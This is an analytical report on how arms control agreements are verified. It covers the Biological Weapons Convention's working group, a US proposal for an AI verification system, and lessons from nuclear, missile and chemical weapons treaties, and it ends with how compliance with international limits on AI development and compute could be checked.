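Making inspections legally binding would also do little if inspectors had weak powers. A cheating state that can decide what inspectors see can accept a visit and show them very little. A new protocol would therefore have to give inspectors more access than Tóth's text did while protecting companies better, and it's not obvious that negotiators could do both.

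### Smaller steps

Revill and colleagues think that a comprehensive treaty with intrusive inspections no longer suits political conditions, because relations between the great powers are worse than in the 1990s. They propose repeating the VEREX study with newer methods, such as microbial forensics (tracing where a microbe came from) and the analysis of public data. They also want members to agree on clear procedures for asking about a suspected violation and for taking a complaint to the Security Council. A larger secretariat, a scientific review body and more help with peaceful biology would support this work.

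A new VEREX would produce no evidence about whether any particular state was cheating. It might make later inspections better at distinguishing violators from compliant states, but only if members then agreed to hold those inspections.

Clear procedures for questioning governments could help sooner. At present an evasive answer is hard to interpret because nobody has agreed what a government must explain, or by when. Suppose that under agreed rules 40 per cent of cheating states and 20 per cent of compliant states failed to give a satisfactory answer. A failure would raise a 30 per cent prior probability of cheating to 46 per cent, and a satisfactory answer would lower it to 24 per cent. These changes are small, but they might persuade other governments that a visit was worth requesting.

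Microbial forensics could produce much larger ratios after an attack or an accident, when there is something to sample, but it could do little to show that a country had no secret laboratory.

The case for small steps is therefore mostly political. Such steps require less of governments and may build the staff and expertise that inspections would need. The risk is that members will treat these steps as a substitute for inspection. They have already done something similar with the yearly returns.

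### The view that biology cannot be verified

Sceptics argue that no acceptable inspection could separate a weapons programme from legitimate biology, because the equipment is dual use, the sites may be small, and whether work breaks the treaty depends on intent. American officials took roughly this view of the protocol in 2001 but have since softened it. In 2021, according to CBW Events, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins proposed a group to study further measures, including some that could "enhance assurance of compliance", a phrase that still left out the word "verification".

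If the sceptics are right, every check has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that its result is about equally likely whether or not the state is cheating. This is plausible for a clean result in a large country. Suppose half of all cheating governments keep their weapons work entirely at undeclared sites. An observer who initially sees a 30 per cent chance that a government is cheating should not lower that estimate below about 18 per cent, however many visits to declared laboratories find nothing.

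The sceptics' argument is much weaker when applied to evidence of a violation. UNSCOM could not read Iraq's intentions, but the missing growth media were far more likely if Iraq had a weapons programme than if it did not. A government that wants a large military capability needs staff, supplies and facilities, and inspectors can detect some false explanations for them.

The sceptics may also be asking too much of inspection. Even a modest chance of detection can deter cheating if the penalties are heavy enough, though the convention provides none.

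Inspectors could sometimes produce strong evidence that a state was violating a biological weapons ban, but they could probably give only moderate evidence that a large, capable state was complying. The most useful checks are those that governments have been least willing to accept.

### The Working Group of 2022 to 2026

In 2022, the Ninth Review Conference put verification back on the convention's agenda by setting up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. The group works by consensus, so any member can block its report.

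The BWC Working Group chair's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, dated 1 October 2025, mainly recommends creating another working group on verification. The new group would develop "concrete compliance and verification measures", possibly legally binding ones, to build confidence and to detect and deter violations. It would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations of alleged violations, and whether the convention needs its own organisation. It would also study how measures work in combination, which VEREX had recommended more than 30 years earlier.

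The draft calls for methods that can supply "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance" in good time. Evidence of compliance will be harder to supply. The draft encourages governments to try out inspections with industry, and states that the yearly returns should not replace verification. The new group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner.

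In February 2026 all members accepted that there should be a new group, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but they have argued about what it may discuss. The United States proposed confining its work to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations objected. Some wanted the group to cover the duty to cooperate on peaceful biology, and others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions.

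Delegations also disagreed about whether measures should be legally binding. The draft repeated a phrase from 2022, "possible legally-binding measures", which negotiators had chosen to leave this question open. Some delegations repeated their 2022 argument that a voluntary verification system cannot be effective. Others thought voluntary measures could supplement a binding core. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States raised questions about the phrase again in August.

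On 21 August, a Dutch diplomat presented a compromise on part of the dispute, in three short paragraphs modelled on Article I. They would let the new group discuss banned activities, agents and toxins (including quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. He said the aim was to avoid prescribing too much about what the experts should discuss. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, asked whether everyone could live with the text, and nobody objected.

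This makes the general purpose criterion part of the new group's work but does not specify how anyone would check it. Negotiators have postponed deciding which quantities are suspicious, a question VEREX also left open.

Delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report when the group met in December 2025, according to CBW Events. By the end of the August 2026 session, they had agreed on 93.5 per cent, including passages accepted only in informal talks. Meyer also gave a figure of 98.2 per cent, but this included text still in brackets.

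These percentages are a poor guide to the chance of success. All agreement is provisional until members accept the whole report, and on the first day of the August session some delegations refused to confirm passages they had already accepted informally. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegations had agreed on almost all the verification paragraphs by the last day. The remaining disputes included export restrictions, money, the powers of the yearly meeting of members, and whether future bodies must also work by consensus. Any of these could block the whole report, including the verification text.

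Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", though the United Nations transcript of his speech shows he was still optimistic. Guthrie heard some delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice. The Protocol would be suitable for investigating attacks, but it bans only use, so it would be a poor basis for finding secret stocks or laboratories.

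The Working Group has one session left. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it for 7 to 11 December 2026. If members adopt a report at that session, the Tenth Review Conference will consider it in 2027.

### The American proposal for an AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised people who remembered that the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001. The disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders notes in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

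American officials gave more detail on 15 December, at a lunchtime event during the convention's meetings in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised AI's potential to help implement, verify and enforce the treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to improve the yearly returns and help governments fill them in. He also mentioned using it to flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks early, trace their source, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

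DiNanno raised verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided questions about how to make sure such a system worked and how to keep people's confidence in it. The United States had not submitted a working paper on the idea.

In August 2026 the United States and Germany held another event, on AI tools for implementing the convention. UNODA's programme separates practical near-term uses from those that require more mature models and more available data. The distinction is sensible, but it postpones much of what Trump announced. Officials do not appear to have specified which violations the system would detect, who would run it, or what would follow an alarm.

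DiNanno's list suggests some sources of data. Software could translate the yearly returns, compare them across years and point out omissions, which the convention's small secretariat doesn't have the staff to do. But the returns would still be the governments' own statements. Published research is plentiful, but scientists in a secret programme are unlikely to publish their most incriminating results. Screening DNA orders is mainly a precaution against criminals and terrorists.

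Trade records look more promising for catching governments, because sellers and exporting countries hold copies that the buyer can't alter. UNSCOM used such records against Iraq without AI. It had trouble getting governments to hand them over, and better software would not fix that.

False alarms would be a serious problem for a system that searched widely. Suppose it examined records from 10,000 laboratories, of which ten were doing banned work, and flagged 90 per cent of the guilty ones and 2 per cent of the innocent ones. It would flag nine guilty laboratories and about 200 innocent ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct, even though an alarm would have an excellent likelihood ratio of 45. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, slightly more than half of the alarms would be wrong.

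The 90 per cent detection rate is also a generous assumption. If most banned work left no trace in the records, the system might flag only two of the ten guilty laboratories. At the original false alarm rate, about 1 per cent of alarms would then be correct, and a guilty laboratory would be about 0.8 times as likely as an innocent one to get a clean result.

Developers would have trouble measuring these rates. Outsiders have confirmed very few violations, most of them before laboratories kept the digital records such a system would read. Developers could invent test cases, but a system that detects invented violations may miss real ones. They also could not safely assume that every laboratory they labelled innocent was innocent.

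The standard "everyone can trust" is also hard to meet because neither Russia nor the United States would have much reason to accept an alarm from the other's system without being able to examine how it works. But if every government could examine the system in detail, a state that was cheating could learn what it detects. Governments might also misuse mistaken alarms. Russia has already taken weak claims about Ukrainian laboratories to the Security Council, and a list of 200 suspicious laboratories would give any government material for similar accusations.

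Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* reasonably concludes that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but could improve how they collect and compare information. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urges members to worry less about the details of the proposal and use the political opening. This advice has some merit because an American president had spoken in favour of verification after more than two decades of American resistance. But American diplomats were still questioning the phrase "legally-binding" 11 months later, so the opening may be narrow.

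AI would probably be most useful for helping people decide where to look. With 200 false alarms for every nine real ones, somebody would have to follow up each alarm by asking questions. The worst cases would require a visit to the laboratory, which the convention still gives nobody the right to make.

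## What have verified arms control agreements detected and missed?

Treaties on missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons have given inspectors a right of entry, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Several ran for decades, long enough to show what their checks could detect. Inspectors made some impressive detections, but they also worked for years in countries with large programmes they did not find.

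### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments first exchanged lists of these missiles and their locations. In the summer of 1988 inspectors visited the listed sites and counted what was there, so each side had a baseline that its own inspectors had checked. Inspectors then watched crews destroy the missiles, 2,692 in all by 1991. For 13 years each side could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. Resident inspectors checked what left one missile factory in each country.

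Satellites did much of the remaining monitoring. Arms control treaties call a state's own remote collection of information "national technical means", and they usually forbid the other side to interfere with it. In its early years, the INF Treaty also required active cooperation. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of its garages for mobile missiles with ranges longer than those the treaty banned, and to leave the launchers in the open for 12 hours. Satellites could then photograph the sites and confirm that the garages held no banned missiles.

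The Soviet government's list left out some SS-23 missiles, a banned type. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it owned some of these missiles, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some too. The Soviet government said it had not listed them because it had already given them away. Inspectors could not have found them because they could visit only Soviet bases in those countries.

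A more serious violation came to light after the inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. American officials later said that Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships, and at shorter range from a mobile launcher. Either set of tests might have been legal on its own, but analysts recognised the violation because they saw that both involved the same missile. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States published little of the underlying intelligence before it left the treaty in August 2019. The earlier inspections would probably not have helped, because they covered only listed sites and an inspector cannot easily judge a missile's range by looking at it.

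### Counting warheads

One long-range missile can carry several warheads under its nose cone, so counting missiles does not give the number of warheads. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, dealt with this by assuming that every missile of a given type carried that type's maximum load. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that this made the treaty depend heavily on telemetry, the data a missile sends back during a flight test.

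START I's counting rule was easy to check but overstated the number of deployed warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that the treaty's last data exchange, in July 2009, listed more than 5,900 deployed US warheads, while the Pentagon put the figure below 2,200.

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each government had to declare its actual total and the number of warheads at each missile or submarine base twice a year, and notify the other when a missile entered or left service. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, so that American satellites could watch for it.

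Inspectors could then turn up at a base, and the host had to tell them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile to check only after they had these numbers. A host with hidden warheads could either give the true numbers, which might contradict its latest declaration for the base, or lie without knowing which missile it would have to open.

The treaty allowed each country ten of these inspections a year, and eight of another kind for weapons that were not deployed. Both countries used all 18 in 2011, and by then they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to the State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. In the next treaty year, the United States had carried out 14 inspections and Russia 12 by October 2012, according to the department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

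The inspections were good at exposing large-scale cheating but poor at exposing cheating on a small share of missiles. If one missile in five carried more warheads than its owner declared, ten inspections of missiles picked at random would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance would fall to 40 per cent if one missile in 20 carried extra warheads, and to about 10 per cent if one in 100 did.

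Russia's later refusal to resume inspections provided a test of how much they had added. The two governments had paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia blocked their return in August 2022, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspectors, but its satellites kept working.

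The State Department reported that throughout 2024 it had "high confidence" that Russia was not engaged in large-scale activity above New START's limits. It could not determine whether Russia had stayed under the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout the year, and thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of that time. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, had listed 1,549 warheads. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number, but called them "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance with the limit.

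The department has better grounds for this confidence than for its public findings on biological weapons. Its judgment is also more precise, because the department states how large a violation it can rule out. Assembling hundreds of extra warheads would mean moving missiles and crews in ways that satellites could probably see. Russia also kept promising to respect the limits, most recently in December 2024, but it refused to discuss American doubts, and its promise added little to the satellite evidence.

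New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. By August, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), no dialogue was taking place. Russia had offered to keep the limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that President Trump said on 19 October he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with the Russian and Chinese leaders at a summit the following month. The United States and Russia must again estimate each other's warheads mostly by remote collection, from a baseline that is now four years old.

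### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles and had no inspectors. It required both countries to build new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could also help guide a missile defence.

In the summer of 1983, American analysts saw in satellite pictures that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed anywhere. But it looked like Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere and pointed towards a gap in their coverage. In 1987 the Soviet government let some American congressmen walk round the unfinished building, but the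 dispute continued. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union later took it down.

Satellites could detect this violation because the treaty restricted where a radar could stand and which way it could face. The only real dispute was over the exception for space tracking, which depended on the radar's purpose. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention depends on purpose throughout.

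Even so, construction had probably been going on for several years before anyone in Washington noticed, and the Soviet Union took another six years to admit the violation. Soviet leaders had known about the American evidence for most of that time, so the evidence alone probably did not change their minds. Gorbachev wanted a new treaty on strategic weapons, and the Reagan administration had said it would not conclude one while the violation remained.

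### Iraq's other buildings and North Korea's plutonium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These inspections, known as safeguards, were originally meant to ensure nobody diverted declared nuclear material to weapons.

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites it had not declared. The agency could legally request special inspections elsewhere but had never used this power to visit an undeclared site. Its inspectors uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers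 and governments gave them intelligence. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a base near Fallujah.

Most of the agency's earlier findings about Iraq were correct, and the declared fuel was there. But the fuel would have been there whether or not Iraq had a secret programme that used other material, so the inspections provided very little evidence about whether such a programme existed.

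The agency did much better in North Korea a year later, under the same kind of safeguards agreement. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. Plutonium changes as it ages, so laboratories can estimate when it was separated, and the results pointed to several occasions over about three years. The samples also did not match the waste that North Korea said came from the same operation. American satellite pictures, which the agency showed to its governing board, suggested that North Korea was hiding two sites that held more waste.

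In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it was leaving the treaty. The samples had shown that the declaration was false, but without examining the waste nobody could work out how much plutonium North Korea had failed to declare. Estimates ranged from a few grams to enough for one or two bombs.

The two cases differed partly because laboratory methods had improved and partly because the agency had become less trusting after Iraq. North Korea had also given inspectors a specific account that evidence from its own equipment could disprove, whereas Iraq had not declared its programme at all.

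Detection halted North Korea's plutonium production only temporarily. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze production under IAEA monitoring, but the agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to deal with the weakness that Iraq had exposed. A state that accepts it has to declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, research on making nuclear fuel, factories that build certain equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter places where the state has declared no nuclear material, and can take environmental samples there. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.

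The longer declaration gives inspectors more statements to compare with one another and with trade records and satellite pictures. The right of access lets them follow up on a mismatch. Under the protocol, a secret enrichment building at Tuwaitha would have been either on the list of declared buildings and open to a visit, or missing from a list that inspectors could check against satellite pictures.

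Even under the Additional Protocol, inspectors generally need a question to resolve before they can visit places outside declared sites, so they depend on leads. The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but North Korea has not, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. A state's acceptance is mild evidence that it is complying, though some governments stay out because of concerns about sovereignty or resentment of the nuclear powers.

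### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Members must declare any chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that produce or use certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed the declared stocks and watched their destruction, which finished in 2023 (OPCW, 2024). They also make around 240 visits to civilian plants in a normal year to check that activity there matches the declarations.

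Routine inspection can establish that a state has destroyed the weapons it declared. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed this for Russia. Six months later, Britain accused Russian agents of using Novichok, a nerve agent, in Salisbury, England. Both could be true, because Russia could have kept or made a small undeclared quantity. Russia denies the accusation. The British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, repeats the accusation and adds that Russian forces in Ukraine are violating the Chemical Weapons Convention by using toxic chemicals in battle.

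Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of hiding a site can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must do its best to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

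No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although several have accused others of violations. A request might reveal an intelligence source, and the accused state could request an inspection in return. The host also has several days before it must let inspectors past the perimeter, so a search might find nothing and make the accused look innocent. These concerns are reasonable in any single case, but after nearly 30 years without a challenge inspection, a state that is cheating will not expect one.

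In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), Fernando Arias reminded member states that his staff "cannot initiate any investigation" under the Chemical Weapons Convention and that only member states could take decisive action on credible allegations of use.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries removed and destroyed them, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Judged by what Syria declared, this was one of the quickest disarmament operations ever.

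The OPCW soon doubted that the declaration was complete, and its specialists compared it with samples, documents and interviews. By October 2024, according to the human rights group SNHR, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times and the inspectors had listed 26 unresolved issues. OPCW investigators also found that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017, three years after the declared stock had left the country. This was very strong evidence that Syria had kept some chemical weapons or made more.

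OPCW members gave Syria 90 days in 2020 to declare its remaining chemical weapons, and took away its vote in 2021 when it did not. President Bashar al-Assad's government still had not complied when rebels overthrew it in December 2024. For ten years, inspectors could show that Syria's declaration was false but could not find what was missing from it.

Syria's new government gave OPCW inspectors access. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. By May 2026 inspectors had visited over 20 locations, and at several undeclared ones they found dozens of bombs and rockets. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some were of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents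 to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that Syria then corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. Syria regained its OPCW voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August it destroyed 42 bombs under OPCW supervision.

Even a cooperative government has trouble proving that nothing is left. The OPCW report says that 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syrian officials had told inspectors about it. Fighting in the region forced the inspectors to leave the country for several weeks in the spring. In November 2026, the OPCW's head said that a team had just found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة* from the state news agency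 SANA. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today, in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, that he did not believe a "100-percent accurate declaration" would ever be possible.

### Why some checks revealed more than others

| Agreement | Who looked, and how | What they caught | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Each side's inspectors until 2001, and satellites and other remote collection | A banned Russian cruise missile, on American evidence | SS-23 missiles in three allied countries |
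| New START | Each side's inspectors until 2020, data exchanges and satellites | No breach of the warhead limit | Possibly a small Russian excess after inspections stopped |
| ABM Treaty | Satellites | The Krasnoyarsk radar | The first years of its construction |
| Safeguards in Iraq before 1991 | IAEA inspectors at declared sites | Nothing | A large enrichment programme |
| Safeguards in North Korea, 1992 | IAEA inspectors with samples, and American satellites | A false account of plutonium production | How much plutonium was missing |
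| Chemical Weapons Convention in Syria | OPCW inspectors with samples, documents and interviews | A false declaration | The hidden weapons, until the government fell |

The right-hand column is certainly incomplete, because it can list only failures that somebody later discovered.

In most of the successes, a government had committed itself to something specific that could be proved wrong, such as the number of warheads on a missile, the position of a radar or 90 grams of plutonium. Checking is easier when satellites can count large objects, but this is not essential. Inspectors in North Korea could compare the declared plutonium figure with physical traces of what the country had actually done, which satellites could not have shown. The biological convention sets no numerical limits, so it gives inspectors much less to check.

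A verified baseline stays useful for years. The American judgement about Russian warheads in 2024 still rested partly on what inspectors had learned before 2020, although that knowledge becomes less useful as the two countries' forces change. In Syria the baseline was false, so inspectors had to begin every later check by asking what the original declaration had left out.

Access on demand is most valuable when inspectors already have a lead. The IAEA knew where it wanted to look in North Korea, and North Korea's refusal made the suspicion much stronger. Nobody asked for such access in Iraq before 1991. Challenge inspections offer more access than almost any other procedure, but governments have got no information from them.

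After detection, the outcome depended less on the quality of the evidence than on what the violator wanted. Gorbachev wanted a new treaty, so he had the radar dismantled. North Korea's leaders wanted plutonium more than membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Assad was willing to lose Syria's vote at the OPCW.

### Scoring treaties on paper

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to measure the strength of verification systems by scoring 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82.

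The score combines six features of an agreement. It gives the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms, how deep the access goes, whether inspections happen automatically, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. It gives less weight to the independence of the inspectors and the provisions for national technical means. The researchers chose the weights by judgement, and an online tool lets users change them.

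The exercise came from a two-day event in April 2026 for about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students, so it is best treated as a first attempt. The ranking at the top is plausible, but some of the lower scores are odd. The Antarctic Treaty, which bans military activity on the continent, scores 17.35, slightly less than the biological convention, even though it lets its main members send observers to any part of Antarctica at any time and the biological convention provides for no inspections. The low weight on national technical means also seems hard to defend, because satellites alone detected the Krasnoyarsk radar.

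The scores describe a treaty's text, not how well the treaty works. New START's text was the same in 2011, when each side carried out 18 inspections, and in 2024, when neither carried out any. A score based on the text would also count the access allowed under the challenge inspection, though nobody has used it.

The danger a weapon poses only partly explains how much verification an agreement includes. In one study, agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher for verification on average than the others, but there are large exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a companion study from the same event by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, classified 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s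 and none in the 2000s.

*Trust but Quantify* attributes the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. This explanation fits the American and Soviet treaties well, but not the fourth-placed Iran deal, under which Iran accepted intrusive inspections and its negotiating partners accepted none. Iran agreed because it wanted relief from sanctions, which suggests that a state will also accept such inspections in return for a sufficient reward.

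## How could compliance with an agreement on AI be verified?

Governments have not agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), but researchers have proposed several kinds of agreement, from compulsory safety tests to a complete halt. People often cite the Biological Weapons Convention when arguing about these proposals, some to show that rivals can give up a dangerous technology together, and others to show that one of them will cheat.

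### What the biological precedent can support

Scher (2025) is cautiously hopeful in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He lists the biological and chemical weapons conventions among the precedents for a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but claims only that they make such a treaty thinkable. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants development to stop.

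The Biological Weapons Convention can't show that the United States and China would accept limits on AI that required major sacrifices, because the United States had already given up its biological weapons, which its officials thought had little value. Scher points out that much more is at stake with AI. The market for ozone-depleting chemicals was worth about $10 billion when governments banned them, whereas the chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. A market's size and a company's value aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still enormous. The INF Treaty and New START are better precedents for an agreement that requires sacrifices, because both sides limited weapons they valued and let inspectors check that they had complied.

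Soviet leaders violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors and set no penalty. Under those conditions, even a small gain makes cheating worthwhile. The violation is therefore weak evidence of what the same leaders would have done if they had expected inspectors, though pessimists use it to predict what China or the United States would do about AI.

This makes a large difference in the earlier breakdown of possible treaty partners, where a state had a 3 per cent chance of being a violator, which no inspections would stop, and a 27 per cent chance of being deterrable. Once the state has cheated on an unverified treaty, those chances become 10 and 90 per cent. If its motives stay the same, it will cheat on another unverified treaty, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that it will cheat on a treaty with good enough checks. These figures are illustrative, and an observer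 who thinks deterrable states are rare will put the chance of cheating despite such checks higher.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared the biological convention with four other arrangements and concluded that any AI agreement would probably need effective verification. The Soviet case supports this conclusion, although the five arrangements differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of inspectors. Their account of Iran also shows that inspectors can depend on outside information. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed the violation.

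### Which parts of AI outsiders can see

Developers create an AI model in a training run, a long computation that sets the numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that many proposals focus on this computing power, or compute, because it needs visible infrastructure and a lot of electricity, sellers can withhold the chips, and anyone with access can count the operations.

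For verification, large training runs are therefore somewhat like missiles. According to Scher, one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much as a fair-sized town. He also thinks about three factories make the main component of nearly all AI chips, though he calls this number speculative.

The finished model is much harder to monitor because it is a file, and someone who steals or secretly copies the weights can run them elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a cheat might have to defeat the protection on only one device to extract a powerful model from a monitored system.

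Research on better algorithms can also be done with few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or the equivalent, for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Small biological laboratories in ordinary buildings are similarly hard to find. The similarity is weaker at the next stage of AI research, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more chips.

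It is hard to verify whether an AI system is meant for military use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors can take physical measurements and trained experts can check them against objective standards. There is no comparable measurement of the harm an AI system could do. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton writes that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. The same is true of an AI model that can plan either deliveries or air strikes.

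How easily an AI agreement could be verified would therefore depend largely on its wording. A ban on AI "for hostile purposes" would recreate the difficulties of Article I, while a cap on the size of training runs would give inspectors something to measure. But size is only a proxy for danger, since developers can train more capable models under the same cap as algorithms improve. Distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites, also weakens the cap. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but the method could eventually let a government divide a banned run among sites that each look harmless.

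### The main proposals

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared computing follows the rules, and that the state does no undeclared large-scale computing at known or hidden data centres. The table compares the main proposals. Most of the readiness judgements come from Ansari (April 2026), and those about staff come from Baker and colleagues.

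| Proposal | What it observes | What it would miss | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration and tracking | Who holds AI chips, and where | Chips that never entered the register, and what any chip computes | How many chips a country has, and their locations | Needs engineering but no new science; secure location devices need more research |
| Data-centre inspection | Chips and equipment at declared sites | Undeclared sites, and most of what the chips compute | Site layouts, and whatever inspectors can get close to | Possible now, if governments allow it |
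| Checks on declared training runs | Whether the chips did the work the operator declared | Work on undeclared chips, and small jobs within the margin of error | Code, training data and weights, unless the method conceals them | Early research |
| Hardware guarantees | What the chips with the device compute | Chips without the device, and flaws in its design | Potentially everything on the chip, if the device has a back door | Research, with no working version ready for a treaty |
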